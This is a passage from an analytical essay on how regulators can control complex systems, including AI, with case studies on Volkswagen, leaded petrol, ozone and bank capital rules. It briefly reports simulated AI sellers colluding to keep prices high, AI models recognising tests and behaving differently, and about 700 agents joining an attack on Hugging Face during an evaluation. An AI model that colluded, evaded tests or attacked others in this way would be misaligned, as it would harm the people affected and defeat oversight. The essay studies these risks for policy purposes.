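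*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent. Using copies of one model helps even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies in a simulated market had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. That evidence is weaker, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some answers may have been in the training data.

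Shared errors do not always harm the people they affect. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If employers ranked people at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interviews, though some of them may have been unsuited to the work. But in a simulation where each employer could hire only one person, applicants on average got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model. The favoured applicants received several offers and could choose among them.

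Shared errors are most worrying where one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes. A bank that uses one company's model to check another's may have much less protection than the models' separate test results suggest, just as Fukushima's backup generators offered little protection against a wave that could flood most of them at once.

### Many agents at once

AI agents can also cause harm together even when each works as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

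To illustrate miscoordination, the researchers trained one model to follow an American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. When the two models had to make way together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each convention works well if everyone follows it, so testing either model alone would have revealed no problem.

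Even simple programs can set off harmful feedback. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to about $24 million. One program set its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above, so both prices rose by roughly a quarter in every round.

Better evidence of real harm comes from German petrol stations. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues (2020), who found that profit margins rose by 9 per cent after stations with local competitors adopted pricing software. Stations without local competitors had no such rise, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just setting prices more skilfully. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted the software, which was also much simpler than a language model.

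For language models, most of the evidence comes from simulations. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 15 such risks. In one simulation, agents acting as sellers began keeping prices high without being told to. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop this when it remained profitable and nothing in the simulated market prevented it. In group discussions, agents tended to follow the majority or an apparent authority even against the evidence. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), which reviews research on groups of agents, cites populations that developed a bias none of their members had shown alone.

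Whether similar behaviour does harm can depend on the information that agents share. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each AI trader's behaviour into a part that corrects mispricing and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more AI traders join a market, the variation that is independent between them averages out, but the variation they share does not. In a test of seven models on 64 trading scenarios, the shared variation was about half the variance of a single model. More capable models also behaved more alike, though this evidence is limited because all 21 pairwise comparisons reuse the same seven models.

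Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. Prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI agents replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The effect reversed when every agent received the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. However, the commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment is better evidence of the danger of shared misinformation than of the effects of similar training.

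METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The incident shows that agents can act together in harmful ways, but a single case is not enough to estimate how often they will.

There is less evidence of failures spreading from AI into infrastructure. Kolt and colleagues imagine AI controlling the water supply that cools the data centres that AI runs on, so that a single fault could damage both. This is a plausible design error, but they do not claim that anyone has made it. The data centres that disconnected from Virginia's grid show a physical link between computing and electricity, but their backup equipment caused the disconnection, and no AI model had to malfunction.

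### A slow loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a society-wide danger in which no AI system needs to seek power and no single event marks the failure. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people's work. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, that reason would weaken.

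Competition could erode people's influence over the economy even if few people wanted that. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. As machines do more of the work, wages make up less of national income and consumers have less power to direct production. Companies that profit from the change can use the money to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for governments to intervene. People might remain comfortable while losing their say in how society uses its resources. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities.

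Kulveit and colleagues argue for this sequence but do not measure it. Their economic figures describe the starting point. Labour has received about 60 per cent of national income in the United States for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A lasting fall in labour's share would fit the theory without proving it because, as they acknowledge, people could still receive income from shares or government payments.

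Much depends on whether people keep political influence when the state no longer needs their labour. Countries with large oil revenues offer a rough comparison. Several Gulf monarchies fund themselves largely from oil and give their citizens little say. Norway has remained democratic, but it had strong institutions before it found oil and still needs its citizens to work, so it is only a partial test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. Those who see AI as a "normal technology" expect it to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. The competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe is familiar from earlier technologies, but their claim that people would lose influence permanently is much harder to support, because it requires every later attempt to regain it to fail.

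### Training, deployment and use

Whether AI resembles a fishery or a cement works depends on which part of the industry a regulator looks at. Training the most advanced models is an unusually concentrated activity. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips for advanced AI, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of them. Hammond and colleagues note that only well-resourced organisations can afford to build the leading models. A government can therefore identify those responsible, which is often impossible with thousands of fishing boats. This advantage may shrink, since newer developers such as DeepSeek have, according to Hammond and colleagues, produced competitive models more cheaply.

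Regulators can find AI developers more easily because the industry is concentrated, but they still have to work out what to require of them. Top-down regulation depends on the authority knowing the hazard and on the activity changing more slowly than the rules. The first condition is harder to meet because AI's abilities are hard to forecast, and the second because AI progresses quickly. Feedback through training data is a smaller obstacle, because developers choose the data and a regulator can ask them about it.

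Shared defects matter most at deployment, when a developer makes a model available. If customers reach the model through the developer's own computers, the developer can correct a fault for all of them at once, so repair is also easier when many products depend on one model. The developer cannot do this for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Errors shared by models from different companies need a separate check. Kim and colleagues point out that leaderboards could track these errors with the data they already collect, since different models often answer the same questions. Laws such as New York City's Local Law 144 require companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but an audit of one algorithm cannot show whether several employers are rejecting the same people.

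AI most resembles the complex systems of the earlier sections when people and firms use it. Agents from many companies respond to one another and to the people around them, and harm may result without any one party being responsible for it. The petrol stations are the best evidence so far that this can happen outside a simulation, and a safety test of the pricing software at one station would not have revealed it. Gradual disempowerment, if it occurs, would also result mainly from use, as employers, officials and consumers each decide how much to leave to machines.

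## How much must a regulator know, and how early?

To prevent harms like these, a regulator would have to notice them in time, have an effective response, and act before the technology became too expensive to change. Several theorists have tried to work out how demanding that is. Each of their results depends on conditions that some industries meet and others do not. The results therefore do not show that nobody can control a complex system from the centre, though people often quote them as proof of it.

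### Twelve disturbances and three responses

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, helped found cybernetics, the study of self-regulation in machines and living things. In the 1950s he explained the limits of regulation with a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, representing the outside world, picks a row (a disturbance). The other, the regulator, sees that choice and picks a column (a response). The cell where the two meet gives the outcome. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible, ideally only one.

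Suppose the table has 12 rows, one for each disturbance, and three columns, one for each response, and that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome then appears at most once in each column, so the regulator can obtain it for at most three disturbances. Across all 12 disturbances, the regulator must therefore produce at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes.

For example, suppose the wind can push an aircraft off course by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, and the autopilot can turn it back by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The autopilot makes no correction for the four smallest errors, turns the aircraft back 4 degrees for the next four, and turns it back 8 degrees for the four largest. The aircraft always ends up 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees off course. No set of three corrections could leave fewer than four possible final errors, and reducing them to one would take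 12 corrections.

Ashby also gave a version for disturbances that are not equally likely. It uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If there are n equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ n, and it is lower if some are more likely than others. The condition on the table means that anyone who knows the response and the outcome can work out the disturbance. Uncertainty about the disturbance therefore cannot exceed the combined uncertainty about the response and the outcome, which is at most H(response) + H(outcome). It follows that:

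H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

If the 12 errors are equally likely, this gives 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four equally likely outcomes. Ashby called the result the law of requisite variety. A regulator needs as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different responses.

A regulator may need fewer responses than there are disturbances, because one response can work against several. A sprinkler can put out fires started by cigarettes, toasters and faulty wiring, so a building doesn't need a separate device for each. If every response gave the same outcome for four disturbances, three responses could be enough for 12 disturbances. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls Ashby's idea "a limited tautology" and warns that people who treat it as a general law may overlook useful ways to control a system. The arithmetic is correct, but only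 evidence about a particular industry can show whether it applies there.

*The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, making more or fewer random movements. This is less of an exception to the law than it seems, because the bacterium chooses repeatedly, and ten choices between two actions allow 1,024 sequences. An agency with few powers can also achieve a lot by using them repeatedly, provided its first mistake is not disastrous.

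The number of outcomes is also a poor guide to danger. Being four degrees off course may be harmless. If one disturbance accounts for 90 per cent of events and the other 11 share the rest equally, the entropy of the disturbances is only 0.8 bits, even though one of the rare ones might destroy the aircraft.

Ashby also applied his law to politics, claiming that Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man. But rulers act through officials, and a safety agency acts through inspectors, courts and the safety staff of the firms it oversees. The law is therefore a much more serious obstacle to a central authority that tries to make every decision itself than to one that delegates. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set goals, a working cycle of observing,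 deciding and acting, and parts whose goals are sufficiently aligned. The paper considers how much power someone has, how often they can intervene and whether they would use that power, so an agency that never dares to revoke a licence has fewer responses than its statute suggests.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

Ashby later made a stronger claim with the engineer Roger Conant. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), they set out to prove that anyone who wants to regulate a system well has to model it. They defined the best regulator as the one that keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

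A regulator might respond to the same state of the system sometimes in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. It could reduce the entropy by always producing whichever outcome is more common overall, so it cannot be the best regulator. The best regulator must produce a single outcome in each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but switching between them adds unnecessary complexity. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one fixed response to each state, which is why Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system.

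This is a very weak kind of model. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that a device that only copied the state of the system would qualify. He also objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly, although finding it out is most of a government inspector's job. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) considers the theorem's premises very unlikely to hold in practice. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove more generally that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But those beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the regulator.

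So the theorem does not show that a safety agency must understand an industry in detail. A rule requiring two exits in every theatre saves lives even if the agency has no theory of how fires start. Wentworth's version is more relevant to an agency watching a new technology. It shows that a regulator must keep a genuine model if it collects information before it knows which decision it will face, can store only a limited amount, may face many different decisions, and wants to make each as well as possible. No real agency decides perfectly, but many have to gather information years before they know how they will use it.

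Conant and Ashby's distinction between reacting to errors and reacting to their causes is more useful here than their theorem. A cow's body generates more heat when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin detect cold air sooner, so it can respond before its blood temperature falls. Regulation that waits for errors can only partly succeed, because some error must occur before the regulator responds. An agency that relies on accident reports has the same problem, whereas one that inspects equipment can sometimes act before an accident.

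Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested a related idea on AI models that check other models' work. On one collection of texts, checkers that saw only the finished text were right 57 to 59 per cent of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50. When the checkers also saw the source material, they scored 78 to 80 per cent. Paying 10 to 17 times as much for a better checker did not make up for the missing source material.

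Poorly informed feedback could also do harm. In a test of following instructions, models met 84 per cent of the requirements at first, but only 70 per cent after revising their answers on the advice of a checker that had not seen the instructions. Simply telling them to revise raised the figure to 87 per cent. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from Ashby's theory failed, so their experiments support giving inspectors access more strongly than they support the theory.

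### Reducing the variety instead

A regulator that has three responses to 12 disturbances may find it easier to remove nine disturbances than to invent nine responses. This is the main reply to Ashby, and aviation authorities follow it. They standardise aircraft, so when an inspector finds a crack in one, a single instruction can cover every aircraft of the same design. They license pilots, which limits the range of mistakes that crews are likely to make. They also ban some hazards outright. Since 2016, international rules have prohibited airlines from carrying lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, because crews had no reliable way to put out a large battery fire.

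Standardised units can fail together, as many data centres in Virginia did when they counted the same three voltage dips. The American political scientist James C. Scott described another drawback of standardising in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that states make societies "legible" by simplifying them, for example by introducing permanent surnames, uniform measures and land registers so that officials can count and tax people.

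One of Scott's main examples is scientific forestry, which began in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so their tables recorded how much saleable wood a forest contained and left out the fodder, fruit, game and medicinal plants that villagers took from it. Foresters then made the forest resemble the tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting trees of one species and age, often Norway spruce, in straight rows.

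The first crop grew very well because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Spruce takes most of a century to mature, so the foresters did not see the problem until the second crop was growing. Scott cites an estimate that pure spruce stands lost 20 to 30 per cent of their output over two or three generations. Storms and insects also did more damage to the uniform stands. The foresters had accurate figures for timber but none for the soil that later crops depended on.

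Scott thought simplification led to the worst disasters only when rulers also had great confidence in their own designs and the power to impose them, and the public was too weak to resist. He acknowledged that large companies also simplify when it is profitable. The German case is less one-sided than it appears, because people had already overused many of the old woods before the foresters replanted them. Simplification is safest when officials can restore what they removed, but a felled forest takes a very long time to grow back.

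### Knowledge that stays local

The villagers knew things about the forest that never appeared in the tables. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that an economy depends heavily on what individuals know about particular times and places. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half-empty. A planning office could not collect all such knowledge, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. Some of it is also hard to put into words, an idea the philosopher Michael Polanyi later summed up as "we can know more than we can tell".

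Prices let people benefit from knowledge they do not have. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they do not know why the price rose. Hayek concluded that a market could coordinate such decisions better than a planner.

Hayek's argument works best against an authority that tries to decide what everyone should produce. A safety regulator usually attempts much less. To limit dust from a cement works, an agency needs to know about dust and lungs, but it can leave the company to find its own customers and suppliers. Market prices also leave out harms that nobody has to pay for. The price of cement does not include the neighbours' lung disease unless the law makes the company pay for it. Hayek accepted this, noting in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the harm from factory smoke does not fall only on the factory's owner. He considered rules on poisonous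 substances and working hours compatible with competition. The data-centre owners in Virginia knew their own equipment well, but nobody charged them for what a sudden disconnection did to the grid.

States can also build their own expertise. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the US Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of its safety inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey did not know about these defects when she first refused the application, but the law allowed her to demand evidence of safety, and she knew enough to recognise that it was missing. Licensing can therefore protect the public from a hazard the regulator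 has not yet identified, although it also delays products that turn out to be safe.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

A company that supplies a regulator with evidence may have a reason to distort it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control, an idea now called Goodhart's law. In an extreme example, Volkswagen designed diesel cars to pass an emissions test without meeting the standard in normal use.

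American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that monitored the steering, speed, air pressure and running time to detect when a car was being tested. During a test, the pollution controls worked fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and the cars could emit up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen later estimated that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

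Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments in the back. They had a grant of about $70,000 from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit. The two Volkswagens they tested emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW mostly complied. California's regulator investigated further, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials threatened not to approve its next models.

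The agency had a clear emissions limit, could measure the pollutant, and knew who made the cars. But the laboratory test was so predictable that repeating it more often would have revealed nothing. In 2017, the European Union began requiring road tests as well. AI models can pose a similar problem because they sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently.

### Small steps and late discoveries

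An authority that cannot predict the effects of a policy can try to learn from smaller changes. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom defended this approach in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He thought officials could not follow the textbook method of listing their aims, comparing every option and predicting all the consequences when a problem was complex. In practice, they compared a few policies that differed slightly from the existing one, and Lindblom argued that they were right to do so. Officials can predict the effects of a small change more easily, learn from it before making the next one, and reverse it if it goes wrong. If one agency neglects a group's interests, another may defend them.

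Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist, replied in 1964 that small steps are adequate only if existing policy is broadly satisfactory and the problem and available remedies stay much the same. A long run of harmless steps is also a misleading guide if the next one crosses a threshold.

A technology may also become harder to change while officials are learning about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology cheaply, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other industries and people's habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early British royal commission on motor cars, which considered dust from untarred roads their most serious problem. By the time the larger problems were obvious, people had built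 whole towns around the car.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to correct, and keeping alternatives available. He did not expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma. The dilemma describes a common tendency, but there are exceptions, such as asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The warning came early enough, but for decades people with the power to act on it did too little.

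The "pacing problem" is the related complaint that technology changes faster than the law. It can arise even when everyone understands the hazard. Engineers explained the first disconnection in Virginia within about six months, yet a rule requiring data centres to stay connected may take three years. Collingridge's dilemma, by contrast, can arise even with something that changes as slowly as a spruce forest. The pacing problem mostly affects detailed rules. A general duty to take reasonable care applies to a new product from its first day on sale, although courts may need years to decide what that duty requires.

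The European Union met both problems with AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators added such rules before they adopted the Act in 2024. AI has since advanced much faster than the EU legislated, as the FrontierMath scores show. But faster legislation alone would not have helped, because a law finished by mid-2022 might have contained almost nothing about the models that now worry regulators most.

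AI is at an early stage in some respects and a late one in others. Many firms already rely on it to write software or answer customers, and would find it expensive to stop. But a developer can still change or withhold a model it has not released. Regulators can intervene before release only if they know enough about the model.

### What regulators can see of AI

The California law SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must publish their safety policies and regularly send state officials summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This gives officials some information about a model before its release, although it comes from the developer's own assessments.

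Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds, and three of them involve death, injury or catastrophic harm that has already happened. The fourth is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would not clearly count. That attack happened during an evaluation, so a regulator who examined only products on sale could also have missed it.

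Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if the computation used to train a model passes a threshold above which extra duties apply. The developer must also report serious incidents. The Act requires AI systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment to log events automatically, though a revision has postponed this duty until at least December 2027.

Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) explains why an overseer may learn little from such logs. At a bank, for example, one AI agent might be allowed to read confidential papers about a takeover, and another to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read the papers, that the second sent a message, and that both had permission. It does not show whether confidential information passed between them, which is what the bank must prevent. More logs of the same kind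 would not help, because the record would have to identify the papers as confidential and trace where the contents of the message came from.

Janssen bases this on constructed examples and has not yet reported results from a planned experiment with experts. Even so, the problem resembles the one on the conventional coal face, where managers measured each task but missed what happened between tasks.

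Access for outside testers varies. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, relies on agreements with developers because no statute entitles it to access. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model and read its answers is somewhat like the checkers who saw a text without its source. Training records, or a version of the model without its safeguards, could reveal dangers that don't appear in its ordinary answers.

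Regulators also need people who can interpret what they receive. The Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office has to promote AI as well as supervise it. The British institute has recruited researchers from the industry, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Commission has stronger legal powers, but the British institute probably has more experience of testing the models. A small team may be enough for some of this work, as it was in the Volkswagen case, but the West Virginia researchers could test the cars on the road without Volkswagen's permission.

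## When does top-down regulation work?

A regulator that knows little about most of an industry can still remove a hazard if it finds the right thing to control. Governments used binding central limits to take lead out of petrol and to phase out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists have measured the results for decades, so these two cases are better evidence than most reported regulatory successes.

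### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking. By the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's press release *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). People breathed in the lead from car exhausts or swallowed it with dust and food. Even small amounts can harm children's brains.

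In the United States, a gallon of petrol contained about 2.2 grams of lead before 1970. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made petrol stations offer unleaded fuel from 1974, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit. It also tightened the limits on leaded petrol, whose average lead content fell to about 1 gram a gallon in 1981 and below 0.1 in 1987, as *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans* reports. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Surveys in EPA's *America's Children and the Environment* (2019), with a later result from EPA (2023), show how much lead children aged one to five had in their blood, in micrograms per decilitre:

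| Years | Median child | Most exposed 5% had at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–80 | 15.0 | 29.0 |
| 1988–91 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
| 1999–2000 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 2015–16 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2017–20 | 0.6 | about 2 |

The median blood lead level of American children has fallen by 96 per cent since the late 1970s. The typical child then had about four times the level at which American doctors now intervene, which is 3.5 micrograms per decilitre according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. Children were also getting less lead from paint and food, but *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* attributes the fall mainly to petrol, because blood lead fell so soon after the lead content of petrol did. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review, found that blood lead fell in every country it examined. Those countries removed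 lead from petrol at different times, so a coincidence is unlikely.

The American programme also used a market. A refinery that used less lead than its limit could sell the difference to another refinery or save it for later. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that this saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with similar rules without trading or saving. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, adds that trading helped small refineries that could not afford new equipment. The EPA still decided how much lead the industry could use, but refineries had some choice about which of them cut first.

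Rules on leaded petrol came about 50 years after public health experts had questioned it. In 2002, 117 countries were still using leaded petrol. Algeria was the last to stop, in July 2021.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam because they were stable and did not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol.

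The first version of the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. That would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer, but the Protocol also required expert panels to review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. Governments can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrial countries can bind them all. In 1990 governments decided to end the use of these CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had more time, and a fund paid for by richer countries helped them switch.

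Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls. If they keep to the rules, the 2022 Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades.

Air measurements also allow scientists to check whether countries are complying. They are harder to cheat than the laboratory tests Volkswagen cheated on, because a secret CFC factory cannot easily hide what it releases into the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Instruments in South Korea and Japan helped researchers trace much of the increase to eastern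 China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

The ozone layer is a complex system. Nobody had predicted the Antarctic hole, which forms because reactions on the surface of icy clouds make the chlorine from CFCs far more destructive. But regulators could stop factories from making CFCs, so they did not have to manage those reactions.

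### Uniform rules and the cost of monitoring

Economists often criticise uniform standards for wasting money. A standard may require the same cut in pollution from a company that can make it cheaply and from one that can't, whereas a tax or tradable permits encourage the first company to cut more. *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* (Latin, 1985) replied that critics were comparing real standards with idealised alternatives. An agency that tailors its demands to each factory must learn about that factory's costs and surroundings, often from the company itself, and every special decision gives someone a reason to sue. A uniform rule requires less information and is easier to enforce.

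*When is Command-and-Control Efficient?* (Grossman and Cole, 1999) compares the total costs of uniform rules and emissions trading, including the cost of monitoring. Suppose two factories must together cut 100 tonnes of pollution. The first can do so for $100 a tonne and the second for $300. If a uniform rule makes each factory cut 50 tonnes, the total cost is $20,000. If they can trade, the first factory makes the whole cut for $10,000. But trading requires the agency to know how much each factory emits, while an inspector enforcing a technical standard may only have to check that a filter is in place and working. If measuring emissions costs $6,000 more per factory than checking filters, trading costs $22,000 and the uniform rule is cheaper.

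Grossman and Cole think the United States was in this position when it passed the Clean Air Act of 1970. The country had 86 monitors for sulphur dioxide and only one for ozone, and half of the state agencies had fewer than ten budgeted posts. By 1990, instruments that measured emissions continuously had become affordable, and Congress introduced tradable sulphur dioxide permits for power stations. Lead in petrol also fits their argument. The lead a refinery adds is much easier to measure than the smoke from thousands of chimneys, and trading worked for lead in the 1980s.

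Grossman and Cole also cite an EPA estimate that the Clean Air Act produced net benefits of $13.7 trillion between 1970 and 1990 (range $4.3 trillion to $28.2 trillion). That estimate compares the Act with having no such regulation, so it doesn't show that uniform standards were better than permits would have been. Some of the Act's standards were clearly wasteful. In 1977 Congress in effect made new coal-fired power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Many companies then switched to cheaper, dirtier coal, and Grossman and Cole think total sulphur emissions may have risen as a result. *Explaining the Persistence of 'Command-and-Control' in US Environmental Law* (Cole, 2017) concludes that efficiency alone cannot explain why such rules have lasted, and neither can habit or the influence of interest groups.

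### What the two successes had in common

Regulators could measure grams of lead per gallon and tonnes of CFCs, and both quantities tracked the harm closely. They also controlled each chemical at a point where few companies handled it, which spared them from dealing with every polluter. Millions of cars emitted lead, but their petrol came from a few hundred American refineries. CFCs leaked from refrigerators and aerosol cans worldwide, but DuPont alone made about a quarter of the supply.

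Substitutes made limits on leaded petrol and CFCs much easier to accept. Refineries could produce good petrol without lead if they invested in new equipment, and chemical companies developed replacements for CFCs. DuPont had opposed early controls but supported an international agreement by 1986. Carbon dioxide is a harder case because power stations, cars, steelworks and boilers all emit it, and many of them had no affordable alternative until recently. Substitutes may also have their own dangers. Some CFC replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the Montreal Protocol to reduce them.

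Finally, the hazard stayed the same while governments negotiated. A molecule of CFC-11 did as much damage in 1996 as in 1987, so a limit that took years to agree on still addressed the right problem. Banks are harder to regulate because they can quickly redesign their products to get around a new rule.

### Do complex systems need complex rules?

The first set of international banking rules, which central bankers and supervisors agreed in Basel in 1988, had 30 pages. The second, in 2004, had 347, and the third, in 2010, had 616. Haldane and Madouros (2012), both at the Bank of England, argued in *The dog and the frisbee* that lengthening the rules was the wrong response to a complex financial system. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee by running so that it sees the frisbee at a roughly constant angle, without calculating wind speed or rotation.

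The Basel rules require banks to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Two main ratios measure whether a bank has enough. The leverage ratio divides capital by all the bank's assets, while the risk-weighted ratio counts safer assets at less than their full value. A bank with $4 billion of capital, $60 billion of government bonds and $40 billion of mortgages has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent. If the rules count the bonds at zero and the mortgages at half their value, its risk-weighted ratio is 4/20, or 20 per cent. A 10 per cent loss on the mortgages would use up all the bank's capital, even though the risk-weighted ratio makes it look very safe.

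The first Basel rules had five risk weights. Later versions let large banks use their own models to estimate risk, and the number of calculations a bank needed rose from single figures to several million. Haldane and Madouros objected that banks based these estimates on too little history. The banks' data on loan losses typically covered 20 to 30 years, barely enough to include one full cycle of boom and crisis. A model with thousands of parameters can fit such a short record closely and still predict badly, because some of the patterns it fits are accidents of that period.

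Haldane and Madouros tested the two ratios on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The simpler measure, the leverage ratio, better predicted which banks would fail or need government help in the crisis that followed. Before the crisis, the 37 banks that did so had leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, a difference that was very unlikely to be due to chance. Their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly from the survivors' ratios.

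A second test gave the opposite result. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better. Haldane and Madouros suggested that complex measures may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. But American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

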